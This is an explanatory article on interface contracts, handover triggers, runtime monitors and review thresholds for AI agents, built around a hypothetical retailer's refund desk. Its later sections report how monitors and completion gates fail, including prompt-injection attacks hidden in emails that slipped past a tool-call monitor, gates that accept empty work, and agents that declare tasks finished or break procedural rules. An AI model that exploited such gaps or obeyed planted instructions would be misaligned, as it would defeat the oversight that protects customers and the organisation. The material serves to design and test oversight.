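# Interface contracts and admission criteria for AI systems inside organisations

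## What is an interface contract for an AI system?

An interface contract for an AI system is a written statement of what the system receives, what it may decide, what it must hand to a person, what it must record, and who is accountable for the result. A good one is specific enough to test. Such a contract is useful to an organisation once an AI system goes beyond advising employees and takes actions itself, such as by paying a bill, closing a complaint or sending a letter to a customer. Many of these systems are agents, meaning they carry out several steps in a row and act through tools such as an email account or a customer database.

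In software engineering, an "interface" is the boundary where two components meet and the rules for passing things across it. Here the boundary is between a machine and the people around it, or sometimes between two machines. The term "interface contract" is not standard. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) proposes a "delegation contract" for each workflow, and researchers who study pilots and autopilots use the term "working agreements".

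Holmström wants the terms of delegation to AI put in writing because AI systems are uneven. A system that handles one task well may fail at a similar one, and its output looks equally polished in both cases. He therefore separates capability from authority. Tests may show that a model can classify customer requests, but the organisation still has to decide whether those classifications should trigger payments.

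### A refund desk, and some terms

A hypothetical retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a day. For each request, a model reads the order record, the delivery record and the customer's message, and estimates the probability that a refund is due. The model is allowed to pay some refunds itself, and clerks handle the other requests. If the model decided every request and got 1% wrong, it would make 100 wrong decisions a day, refusing some refunds that were due and paying some that were not.

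A switch point is a place in a process where the authority to decide passes between an AI system and a person, or between two systems. At the refund desk, one occurs when the model puts a request in a clerk's queue instead of deciding it. Others occur when a clerk reopens a case that the model closed, or when a fraud-screening program freezes a payment that the refund model approved.

"Switch point" is not an established term, so anyone searching the literature will need the alternatives. Research on human-machine teams uses "transition points". *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on air traffic management, uses "hand-over" for the moment when automation reaches the limit of its autonomy. Holmström calls the conditions that force a switch "escalation triggers". Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, uses "escalation policies" for the rules that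 contain such conditions. Machine learning researchers call the machine's side of the switch "deferral", meaning that the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.

Admission criteria are the conditions a system must meet before its first use in real work. They usually require validation, in which people able to challenge the developers check that the model performs as expected for its intended use. They may also require a shadow run, in which the model receives real requests but nobody uses its answers, or a canary release, in which it handles a small share of real requests and gets more only if its results on agreed measures stay acceptable.

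Promotion criteria apply after admission, when someone wants to give a system already in use more authority, a wider scope or less review. Letting the refund model pay larger sums would be a promotion. Holmström would treat it as a new authorisation that needs its own evidence, however well the model has handled small refunds. Demotion means withdrawing some or all of a system's authority after an error, a change or a loss of evidence.

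The system owner is the named person accountable for the system's use and results, which means they must explain and justify decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Holmström gives this role to the manager of the workflow, as the person closest to the consequences, and has a more senior manager approve the level of autonomy. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and it may belong to someone else, such as a clerk who checks refunds while the owner stays accountable for the desk. Neither person can explain much without an audit trail, the records from which a third party can reconstruct what was decided, by what or whom, and under which rules.

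### The software ancestor

The word "contract" came into this field from programming. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) explains the idea with the example of a Paris courier. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. In return, the courier delivers it within four hours and need not deal with packages that exceed those limits or are unpaid. The contract protects both sides by stating the least the courier must do. Meyer asked for "an explicit roster of mutual obligation and benefits" at every interaction between two parts of a system, in a passage that Venners put to him in the interview *Design by Contract*.

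Meyer applied the same idea to software. A precondition must hold before an action, and the program that requests the action has to guarantee it. A postcondition must hold afterwards, and the routine that performs the action has to guarantee it. An invariant holds throughout. At the refund desk, a precondition might be that the request matches an order in the records, a postcondition that the money went to the card used to buy the goods, and an invariant that total refunds on an order never exceed its price.

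A contract is useful because it assigns fault for a breach, to the caller if a precondition fails and to the routine if a postcondition fails. Meyer was arguing against "defensive programming", the habit of making every component recheck everything just in case, because redundant checks add code in which faults can occur. His rule makes exactly one party responsible for each condition. Holmström describes offices that lack such a rule, where staff upstream of the AI system do less analysis of their own, staff downstream assume that somebody has already checked, and nobody does the verification that everyone is supposed to share. An office should probably keep more double checks than Meyer would allow in a program, because clerks and models fail less predictably than routines do, but it can still name one person responsible for each check.

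The analogy fails for the most important clause. Meyer's conditions are true or false, and a program can test them as it runs. Whether a refund was due is also true or false, but nobody at the desk can test it when the payment is made. If they could, the retailer would not need a model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that people use machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot write the desired behaviour as program logic. It adds that changing one input may alter how a model uses all the others, so a promise that held for last month's version may not hold for this month's.

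An interface contract therefore contains two kinds of promise. Some are hard limits on actions, such as a cap on how much the model may pay. Others can only be statistical, such as a maximum share of wrong payments in a sample that clerks recheck. For agents, Foster wants to keep preconditions, postconditions and invariants but extend them to cover uncertain effects and facts that the agent cannot observe. He would also have contracts mark which actions are reversible and demand a stronger justification for those that are not. This matters at the refund desk because money paid to a fraudster may never be recovered, whereas sending a request to a clerk unnecessarily wastes only a few minutes. Foster's article is a research agenda, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet combined the separate mechanisms into a working system.

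### Levels of automation and working agreements

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, encountered the same problem in cockpits and control rooms. Its best-known tool is a ten-step scale of automation, which starts with a person doing everything. Around the middle, the machine proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the top, the machine decides and acts without consulting anyone. According to the web essay *Behavioral Contracts for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

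That separation matters more than whether the scale has ten levels. Within one request, the refund model can be near the top of the scale for reading order records and near the middle for paying out money. *Designing by Degree* presented experts in the field with three designs for an uncrewed naval vessel. Two used a uniform kind of delegation, and the third used different levels at different stages of a decision. The experts found that the mixed design best fitted operational, regulatory and technical reality. This is expert opinion about designs, so it is limited evidence that mixed designs lead to better decisions, but it does count against describing a whole system with a single level.

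Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, as summarised in the same web essay, consider the scale too crude because people and machines depend on each other as they work. They focus instead on whether each side can observe, predict and direct the other. Another limitation is that a level describes only how authority is divided at one moment, whereas an organisation needs to know when that division changes.

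Working agreements, a concept from human-autonomy teaming, fill that gap. The field studies people and automated systems that rely on each other to finish a task. In 2017, Gutzwiller, Espinosa, Kenny and Lange described working agreements as a reusable design pattern: before work starts, people settle who does which task, when a task changes hands, and when a person may override the machine. Neighbouring air traffic control centres have long had a similar arrangement between people, using letters of agreement that set out how one centre passes an aircraft to the next.

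*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, gives part of the reason for writing down what a good team would work out for itself. Airline pilots who have never met can form a crew quickly because each has trained on the same standard procedures and knows what to expect of the other. A model and a clerk have a greater need for written procedures, since the model will not pick up the habits of the office informally. An experiment by Schelble and colleagues (2022), cited in *Behavioral Contracts for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, is consistent with this. It found that sharing goals explicitly did more for mutual understanding in teams of people and software agents than in teams of people alone. Shively and colleagues also note that good crews adjust the division of labour, so that when one pilot has too much to do, the other takes over some of it.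 An agreement for the refund desk would need a comparable clause for the week after Christmas, when the clerks' queue overflows.

There is little evidence that working agreements improve results. According to *Behavioral Contracts for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2022 review by O'Neill and colleagues covered 76 experiments on human-autonomy teams, all conducted in simulations. One student thesis, *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, tested agreements directly in a simulated emergency with thirteen firefighters and eleven researchers who specialise in the subject. It concluded that agreements "likely improve" team performance on decisions that involve values. A simulation this small, with so many specialists, is weak evidence of how agreements would work at a retailer's refund desk.

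### What counts as one decision

A contract about who decides needs a way to distinguish one decision from another. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) defines a decision point as a triple, *d* = (*X*, *I*, *J*), where *X* is the available options, *I* is the information available at the time of the choice, and *J* is a criterion that scores each option under the conditions at that time. A decider is any rule that takes the information and returns an option, so it can be a person, a fixed formula or a language model.

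At the refund desk, the options are to pay, to refuse or to pass the request to a clerk. The information is the order, the delivery record and the customer's message. The criterion weighs wrong payments and wrong refusals against the cost of a clerk's time. Writing these down exposes disagreements. The finance department may care mostly about wrong payments and the customer service department about wrong refusals, in which case they have been treating two different decisions as the same one.

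Tan's paper is about systems software, such as the programs that manage a computer's memory, and it proposes a definition without testing it in use. Two of its distinctions still apply well to AI systems. The first is between who makes a decision and who may change the decision-maker. For example, a contract is incomplete if it covers the clerk who can overrule the model on one request but not the engineer who can edit the model's instructions and so affect all 10,000.

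The other distinction concerns decisions that shape later ones. When the retailer's management rules that customers may return worn shoes, it changes the refund decision itself without deciding any particular request. Tan would have humans make the decisions at the top of this chain, which set the system's purpose and the meaning of "correct". He also separates the decision that produces a new version of a component from the decision that admits it, and "admission" above refers to the second.

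### A contract without a court

Holmström states that his delegation contract is an internal record with no legal standing as an agreement. The retailer may well also have a legal contract with the vendor that supplies the model. That contract binds two companies, can be enforced in court, and typically covers price, availability, data protection and liability. The interface contract binds departments and named people inside one organisation, which enforces it by suspending the system or narrowing what it may do. A retailer can have a vendor's guarantee that the model will answer 99.9 per cent of requests within a second and still have no rule on who may let it pay out 400 euros. The interface contract also cannot cancel the retailer's legal duties.

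A model cannot owe anything, unlike the courier in Meyer's example, who can owe a delivery. Every obligation that the contract seems to place on the model must therefore fall on a person or team: those who supply the order data, those who maintain the model, or the system owner.

### When nobody writes it down

Suppose the retailer skips all this. At first the model only recommends refunds, and clerks pay them. Then a designer places the recommendation beside a "Pay" button, and a manager sets an hourly target. Clerks can now agree with the model in one click but must type a reason to disagree. Some months later, an engineer lets small refunds go out without the click because the clerks nearly always agreed. The model now has authority to spend money, though nobody formally decided to grant it. Holmström describes how screen defaults, access permissions and throughput targets can lead to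 this, using a customer billing desk as his example. He reports no field trial of his remedy and no count of how often the drift occurs, though the mechanism is plausible.

A model can also come to influence decisions its owner doesn't know about. Sculley and colleagues, writing from experience at Google, warn of "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. Suppose the refund model writes its probabilities to a log. The fraud team finds them and starts to flag customers with low scores, and the marketing team stops sending those customers vouchers. When the refund team later corrects a fault that had made all scores too low, the fraud list changes overnight, but nobody on the refund team knows the list exists. Even though the correction improves the model, it does damage because the other systems had adjusted to the old error. If the fraud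 flags then enter the order records that the model reads, the model is partly learning from its own output. Sculley and colleagues suggest access restrictions or strict service-level agreements, which fix what a supplier provides and to whom, because engineers with a deadline will otherwise use whatever signal is easiest to get.

Suppose a customer returns one of two items and is refunded for both. The warehouse may have recorded two returns, the model may have misread a correct record, or a clerk may have approved the payment after a one-second glance. Under a contract of Meyer's kind, the warehouse's error is a failed precondition and goes to the warehouse data team, while the model's error is a failed postcondition and goes to whoever maintains the model. The clerk's approval is a fault only if the contract specified something for the clerk to check. Without a contract, each department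 can blame another, and the retailer still has to find out who may stop the payments on a Sunday and whether its approval of the old model covers the version the vendor has since installed.

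## What does the contract say, and how is it enforced?

A contract of about a page could settle most of the retailer's open questions, including who may stop the payments on a Sunday. The contract below and its figures are hypothetical.

1. Purpose. The model handles refund requests for goods from the online shop. It does not handle requests that mention an injury, a death or a lawyer. No other team may use its scores.
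2. Inputs. The model reads the order record, the customer's message and a delivery record no more than 15 minutes old.
3. Permitted actions. The model may pay up to €100 per order, to the card used for the purchase, and up to €200,000 a day in total. It may not refuse a refund or change an order record.
4. Handover. The model passes a request to a clerk if the probability that a refund is due falls below the threshold in the annex, if a record is missing, out of date or at odds with another, if the sum exceeds a limit, or if no clause here covers the case.
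5. Evidence. The clerk sees the customer's message, both records with their times, the model's probability, the reason for the handover and the exact payment under consideration.
6. Reviewer's powers. The clerk may pay, refuse or ask the customer for more information. Any shift supervisor may stop all of the model's payments at any hour.
7. No answer. A request that no clerk has opened after 24 hours goes to the duty supervisor. Silence never counts as approval.
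8. Quality. Each week clerks recheck a random sample of 500 payments that the model made. No more than 1% may be wrong.
9. Records. For every request the desk keeps the inputs, the versions of the model and the contract, the action, and the name of anyone who approved it.
10. Owner. The head of refunds answers for the results, the warehouse data team for the delivery records, and the machine learning team for the upkeep of the model.
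11. Expiry. The contract ends on 31 March, or as soon as the vendor changes the model. After that the model may recommend refunds but not pay them.

### The reasons behind the clauses

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a template with most of these clauses. A business owner approves the behaviour, and an engineering lead maintains the tests. Each rule keeps its number permanently, so a test of rule 4 always refers to the same rule. Tool names and alarm settings stay out of the contract, which lets engineers change them without reopening it. Song illustrates the method with two worked cases and acknowledges that neither is a controlled experiment.

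The clause on inputs guards against mistaking a failed search for evidence of absence, an error that Song considers common and damaging. A blank delivery record may mean that the parcel never came back, or it may mean that the warehouse database timed out. Song proposes that the system label each piece of evidence as found, searched for but absent, unavailable because the search failed, or out of date. If any required item lacks a value, the agent may only hold back or pass the case on. The contract must also specify whether "searched for but absent" counts as a "no", which depends on how complete the source is.

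Limits on actions can apply to more than money. *Agent Contracts* (2026) covers caps on resources and time, including how a budget is divided when one agent delegates to others, but leaves rules on human approval to future work.

The handover clause lists several triggers because they call for different responses. Song distinguishes between abstaining when the evidence is inadequate, escalating when an accountable person should decide, and asking the customer to clarify an ambiguous request. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for messages between people and agents, has the agent state a category each time it abstains. At the refund desk, a sudden rise in "insufficient evidence" would suggest a problem with the warehouse database, while a rise in "policy conflict" would suggest a problem with the rules.

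The same protocol lets an agent ask a person a quick question and proceed with a default answer if nobody replies in time. Its example is a customer with two open orders who mentions cancelling only one. A default is reasonable when the action is easy to undo. At the refund desk, it would let the agent pay refunds without approval whenever too few staff were available to reply, so clause 7 rules it out.

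Clause 5 includes the probability as well as the recommendation because a form with "refund due: yes" looks the same whether the model's probability was 96% or 61%. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one component passes on an uncertain intermediate decision without its uncertainty, and the next component treats it as settled. Conditions can weaken in the same way. In a test from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), one agent finds that an approval is missing, a second step writes the handover note, and a third agent acts without access to the original policy. Under the baseline rule, an explicit blocker stops the action but a caveat does not. The clerk's screen should therefore have a separate field for "do not pay until the warehouse confirms", rather than leave it to a sentence in a summary.

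Giving reviewers powers in a contract does not ensure that they use them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. It suggests planting flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. The retailer could add this test to clause 8.

*Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026) proposes recording six fields at each handover: the original commitment, what changed, who or what changed it, the supporting evidence, how to contest or repair it, and what it allows to happen next. Nobody has implemented this list, and most of the fields are for someone who later wants to know where a case went wrong.

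### A handoff contract for recruiters

Recruitment has a more detailed proposal. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed 40 representative works on AI in hiring and concluded that researchers have diagnosed its risks better than they have tested remedies. They argue that a handoff should be a protocol "rather than a button labeled 'human review'", and they divide it into five parts:

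- Trigger. Uncertainty, missing mandatory evidence, conflicting sources, sensitive information, policy exceptions and any irreversible outside action send the case to a person.
- Evidence bundle. The reviewer sees the request, the pool of candidates, the filters applied, the source for each criterion, the uncertainty, the model version and the exact action proposed.
- Authority. The reviewer is competent for the decision and can request information, override the system or stop the workflow.
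- Execution boundary. Recommending a candidate and acting on the recommendation are separate steps. Sending a rejection, issuing an offer and saving a profile each need explicit authority and leave their own log entry.
- Contest and learning. The reviewer gives a reason for an override, the candidate has a way to object where the rules require one, and the organisation evaluates people and system together.

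The last two parts go beyond the sample contract. Clause 3 lets the refund model decide and pay in one step, which is tolerable for €100. A separate step and a route for objections matter more for applications, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a machine misread a date. The refund desk should also have a route for objections, because the customer is the one who knows when a clerk has wrongly refused a refund.

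Zhao and Wei call the scheme an outlook and say that nobody has validated it. They would compare it with ordinary review, with the same reviewer time for both, and measure decision quality, delays and appeals. The closest real example they found is a UK Department for Education system that checks apprenticeship advertisements. It runs 11 checks and sends a case to a person when a check fails, and it sends riskier cases to people more often. The department described the system before putting it into use.

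*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler device, a "mode switcher" that lets people turn an AI component on or off. The catalogue's patterns come from 205 academic and 69 industry items, so inclusion means that somebody proposed or used a pattern, not that a trial showed it to work. A switch also needs a contract to govern its use. At the refund desk, clause 6 names who may use it, and clauses 7 and 10 name the people who must handle the queue afterwards.

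### Contracts for systems that vary

Meyer's conditions suit a routine that always returns the same output for the same input, because one passing test shows that the routine will handle that input correctly every time. A language model may pay a refund on Monday and escalate an identical request to a person on Tuesday, so a passing test shows only that it can act correctly. Such a system will breach a contract that demands perfect behaviour almost immediately.

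Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* replaces "always" with a probability, and Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate its definitions in full. They distinguish hard rules, where a single violation breaches the contract, from soft rules, which the agent may break if it recovers soon enough. An agent "(*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfies" a contract if two statements hold for sessions that begin with the preconditions met:

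- With probability at least *p*, the agent keeps every hard rule at every step of the session.
- With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft rules that the agent keeps falls below 1 − *δ*, it returns to at least 1 − *δ* within *k* steps.

Here *p* is the required reliability, *δ* is the tolerated lapse and *k* is the time allowed for recovery. Suppose the refund model has five soft rules, such as answering in the customer's language and citing the returns policy, with *p* = 0.95, *δ* = 0.2 and *k* = 2. It may break one of the five without consequence. If it breaks two, it must be following at least four again within two steps. It must meet this standard in at least 95% of sessions.

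The same *p* would be far too lax for the hard rules, which the model should never break. With 10,000 sessions a day, it would allow violations in 500 of them. To enforce a cap on payments, the retailer needs a program that blocks any payment above it.

Anyone comparing products also needs to know how each source defines its symbols, because the same letter can have different meanings. In *AgentAssay* (2026), *k* is the number of consecutive observations over which the success rate must exceed *p*, and *δ* is the maximum allowed score for behavioural drift. Song uses *k* for the number of repeated trials of one scenario, all of which the agent must pass. With *k* = 4, an agent that succeeds in 95% of independent trials would meet Song's requirement only about 81% of the time.

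Bhardwaj tested the original scheme in 1,980 sessions, with 200 scenarios and seven models from six vendors. Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. Recovery from soft violations was complete for the frontier models but as low as 17% among the others, so the recovery clause is much harder for some models to meet than for others. The monitoring also detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts had missed. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without monitoring has no way to report a soft violation, so this figure shows the benefit of having monitoring at all, not an advantage over another detector. These results come from a benchmark, not from an organisation's daily work.

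Someone also has to estimate whether the system meets *p*. Staff who watch a dashboard tend to stop counting when the number looks good, which invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a test that stays valid however often people look. They simulated 8,000 streams of results from a system that succeeded exactly 80% of the time. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the test wrongly certified the system as better than 80% in at most 4.71% of streams. They limit a certificate to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of components that produced it. Clause 11 likewise ends the contract when the vendor changes the model.

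### Stopping an action before it happens

Certification estimates how often a system keeps its contract. Enforcement prevents a particular breach, so the check has to run before the action takes effect. A program that inspects a refund after the bank has sent it can withhold the confirmation from the agent, but it cannot get the money back.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each tool call before it runs. Each of its "assume-guarantee" contracts pairs an assumption about what the environment must supply, such as valid authorisation from a policy service, with a guarantee about what the agent must then do, such as paying only within the authorised limit. As with Meyer's preconditions, this split helps to identify which side is at fault when something goes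 wrong.

The contracts can refer to earlier events as well as to the current call. In one example, an approval must come before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. If the agent has the approval but proposes to pay $50, the monitor rejects the call. Depending on the contract, the monitor can block an action, redirect the agent to a safer one or escalate to a person. It also sends the agent a short explanation, for instance that the agent must check the policy first. Some duties can be violated only when the session ends. If every refund requires a confirmation to the customer, the duty stays open until the agent sends one or the session closes.

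Xiao and colleagues write these rules in a formal logic of sequences and translate them into small state machines. No language model takes part in the check, so the same record always gets the same verdict. They tested the monitor on 40 simulated customer service tasks in each of seven fields, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
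|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker version of the model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. This is probably the most useful result for an organisation that changes models often. The test favoured ContrAgent, because the benchmark's procedures are written as explicit conditions, and few returns policies are written that way. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

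A second test checked whether agents followed the rules as well as whether they got the right result. Claude 3.7, also from 2025, reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field. It did not complete any task four times without breaking a rule. This was due in large part to one rule, which forbids messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. The model broke it in 97% to 99% of its otherwise successful runs. Still, a retailer that checks only whether the right customers got their money would not notice if an agent skipped the approval.

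### Who declares the job finished?

Suppose an agent works through 300 disputed refunds overnight and reports in the morning that it has finished. According to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), that report is enough to close the task in the dominant agent frameworks. The paper proposes giving the decision to a "gate", a separate check that the agent cannot edit. Each task would have a worker, a gate and a budget, and the system would mark it as done only when the gate's verdict is recorded in a log that later entries cannot overwrite. An outsider with the log could confirm that the verdict exists.

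At the refund desk, a gate could compare the bank's payment file with the list of approved refunds. The budget keeps the agent from trying forever, and part of it stays in reserve so that an agent that has used up the rest can still write a handover.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that their loops end and that no task reaches "done" without a verdict, though neither proof shows that the verdict is correct. The proof that the loops end requires a single repair budget for the whole process when a later step can send work back to an earlier one. If each step has its own budget, two steps can return work to each other indefinitely.

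### Three components at 95%

Most processes use more than one model. Suppose one component reads the delivery record, another decides the refund and a third sends the payment, and each meets its contract in 95% of runs. If their failures are independent, all three meet their contracts in 85.7% of runs (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If nobody knows how the failures are related, the figure could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It is 85% if no two components ever fail in the same run, because the failures then affect 15 runs in every 100, and 95% if all three always fail in the same 5 runs.

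With *m* components, the joint success rate is at least the sum of their individual rates minus (*m* − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the lowest individual rate. Ten components at 95% succeed together in 50% to 95% of runs. The figure is 59.9% if they fail independently. For four components at 75%, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Handovers can also fail. If each of the two in the refund chain arrives intact 98% of the time, independently of everything else, the chain's success rate falls from 85.7% to 82.3%.

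Multiplying success rates is fairly cautious for a chain, since a chain whose components tend to fail together succeeds more often than the product of their rates, but multiplying miss rates is dangerous for a double check. Suppose two reviewing programs each miss 5% of wrong payments. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of wrong payments get past both, but if they share blind spots, 5% do, twenty times as many.

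Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents in a chain fail on the same task. They ran 18,000 retail and finance tasks in which one agent passed its work to a second and ordinary code scored the results. In the 6,000 tasks where both agents ran the same small model, the first failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. Both failed in 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. When at least one agent failed, both did 90% of the time, so the second would have been nearly useless as a safeguard. The overlap also meant that the whole chain succeeded in 59.7% of tasks, more than the 38.1% expected from independent failures.

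Part of the overlap could arise because a bad handover spoils the next agent's work, but the effect also appeared in further tests where the agents worked separately. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap to 74% or 79%, and using a model from another vendor made no consistent difference. These figures may not carry over to stronger models. With Grok 4.5 as the first agent, failures were much rarer and the overlap among them was 29%.

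The retailer's simplest option is to run the whole chain on the same cases and count the successes. If it has only partial data, it can calculate a guaranteed minimum from how often pairs or groups of components succeed together. In one set of 717 tasks, four agents all succeeded on 53.3%. Data on pairs alone supported a minimum of 24.6%, and adding groups of three raised it to 41.2%. Fitting a standard statistical model to the dependence between components can give an answer that looks more precise but is misleading. In a simulation that Bhardwaj and colleagues designed to expose this problem, a minimum meant to be valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of trials with 250 runs each and in 1% of trials with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

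### Missing exceptions and faulty monitors

No contract lists every exception. The retailer's contract won't have a clause for a postal strike that makes thousands of delivery records wrong in the same way. The usual solution is to list what the model may do and send everything else to a person, as clause 4 does. Song also counts a justified abstention or escalation as an acceptable outcome, and proposes that staff turn each surprise in production into a new test scenario.

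That reply works only when something marks the case as unusual. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 models. The attackers had hidden instructions in emails and other material that the agent read. ContrAgent, whose rules were written without knowledge of the attacks, cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and the rest used values that were legitimate in themselves. The postal strike resembles the second group, because every refund would look normal. The daily cap limits what the retailer can lose before somebody notices, and the random recheck in clause 8 gives clerks a chance to notice.

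A monitor can also be wrong, and a wrong approval looks the same as a correct one. Bhardwaj and colleagues, in *Bounded Loops*, searched their own catalogue of 69 automated tasks for faulty gates and found 47, all in code that had shipped and passed review. These gates could pass work because the thing they were meant to check was absent. At the refund desk, for example, a rule that every payment in the file must have an approval accepts an empty file. A later audit found a different fault in three checks, which relied on a value supplied by the party being checked.

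After repairing the gates, they tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the gates accepted none. Then, without changing the gates again, they introduced new kinds of damage, and the gates wrongly accepted 23.3% of the newly damaged work. The perfect score had shown only that the old tests could no longer reveal faults in the gates. A retailer that tests its monitor by planting wrong payments should therefore keep changing the kind of error it plants.

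Retries give bad work more chances to get through an imperfect gate. If a gate accepts 5% of bad work and an agent submits four bad attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 19% if the errors are independent. Adding a language model as a second judge helps if both it and the fixed check must approve, because the model can then reject more work but cannot let through anything the fixed check would have stopped.

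Policies can also be mistranslated into formal rules. Xiao and colleagues use a language model to draft formal rules from policy documents, then translate each rule back into ordinary language for a person to review. If a monitor that checks payments crashes, it should "fail closed", meaning that no payments go out until it works again. The log should mark those cases as unchecked, because counting them as compliant would inflate the success rate. The supervisor's power to stop payments should not depend on the monitor.

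## Which decisions should the machine take, and which should go to a person?

The retailer still has to work out the probability below which the refund model passes a request to a clerk. Confidence is only one basis for handing over a decision. Under the contract, a clerk also decides every refusal because of its consequences, however confident the model is. Requests with an out-of-date delivery record go to a clerk because information is missing, and requests that mention an injury are excluded because of the kind of case they are. Most contracts need several of these criteria, because a model can be 99% confident about a request it should never handle.

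### Calculating the threshold

The standard calculation comes from character recognition. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow considered a machine that reads characters and can reject any it might misread. Rejecting a character incurs a loss, since a person then has to look at it, but a wrong reading incurs a larger one. Chow's rule is to reject a character whenever the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from rejecting it. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejected characters.

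This rule has no term for mistakes by the person who takes over, so the retailer has to add one. Let *p* be the probability that the model's decision is right, *L* the cost of a wrong decision, *c* the cost of a review, and *e* the share of reviewed requests that clerks get wrong. The expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L* if the model decides and *c* + *e* × *L* if a clerk does. The model should defer when

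(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c* + *e* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *e* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the retailer €200 on average, counting the money, the correction and any lost business. A review costs €5, and clerks get 4% of reviewed requests wrong. The expected cost of sending a request to a clerk is then 5 + 0.04 × 200 = €13. The model's decision costs the same when its chance of error is 13/200, or 6.5%, so it should decide only at 93.5% confidence or more. At 90%, the model's decision has an expected cost of €20, and the request should go to a clerk. At 96%, the expected cost is €8, and a review would add €5.

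If clerks never made mistakes, the threshold would be 97.5%. The more mistakes they make, the lower the threshold falls and the more cases the model decides. A retailer whose threshold falls for this reason should probably look at its clerks' training and tools before counting the saving.

Higher stakes raise the threshold, but never above 96%, because beyond that point the model is more reliable than the clerk. With €2,000 at stake, the threshold is 95.75%. Yet few retailers would let a model pay out €2,000 at 97% confidence, and they have decent reasons. A longer review would be more accurate, and if 40 minutes of a clerk's time cost €25 and cut the error rate to 1%, the threshold would rise to 97.75%. Large claims are also rare, so there are few past cases for checking the model's confidence. And the rule counts one loss of €20,000 as no worse than a hundred losses of €200, which may be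 true for a large retailer but not for a small one.

A reversible error has a lower *L*. If the model files a request under the wrong product and somebody can correct this for €10, the threshold drops to 46%. The lower threshold applies only if somebody notices the error, because an undetected error is irreversible in practice, even if it would have been easy to fix.

### How many clerks does it take?

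Suppose 12% of the 10,000 daily requests fall below the threshold. At 8 minutes each, these 1,200 reviews take 160 hours, which is enough work for 23 clerks on seven-hour shifts. The clerks would have one hour to spare between them, so a rise from 12% to 13% would require two more. The weekly recheck of 500 payments, also at 8 minutes each, takes another nine or ten clerk-days.

If the retailer has only 15 clerks, either each request gets 5.25 minutes or a queue forms. Clerks who spend 8 minutes on each request finish 787 and leave 413 unfinished. Within days, hundreds of requests would pass the contract's 24-hour limit and go to the duty supervisor.

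Clerks who hurry will probably make more mistakes. A 5.25-minute review costs €3.28, but if the error rate doubles to 8%, the expected cost of sending a request to a clerk rises from €13 to €19.28. The threshold should then fall to about 90.4%. The retailer has to set the threshold and the staffing together, since each affects the other.

The retailer can also lower the threshold until only 787 requests a day fall below it. If that threshold is 90%, a request just under it has an expected cost of €20 if the model decides it, compared with €8 for a clerk's mistakes. One more review would therefore save €12 and cost €5, so the retailer should hire more clerks. If it can't, reviewing the least certain requests still prevents the most errors, by Chow's result, as long as clerks are equally good at all requests.

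### Does 95% mean 95%?

These calculations assume that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 95% of the decisions it makes at 95% confidence are right. If only 90% are right, each of these requests costs the retailer €20 when the model handles it, which is €7 more than the €13 it would cost with a clerk. The requests still aren't handed to a clerk, because the model's confidence scores are all above the threshold.

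*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that many image and text classifiers of the time were much more confident than accurate. Rescaling their scores by a single number, fitted on cases kept out of training, corrected most of this overconfidence.

A calibrated model can still be useless for choosing which requests a person should review. If a model is right 93% of the time and gives every request a score of 93%, its calibration is perfect, but the scores do not show which requests are more likely to be wrong. A model that ranks requests well but gives the wrong percentages is easier to work with, because the retailer can sort past payments by score and find the score at which 6.5% of them were mistakes.

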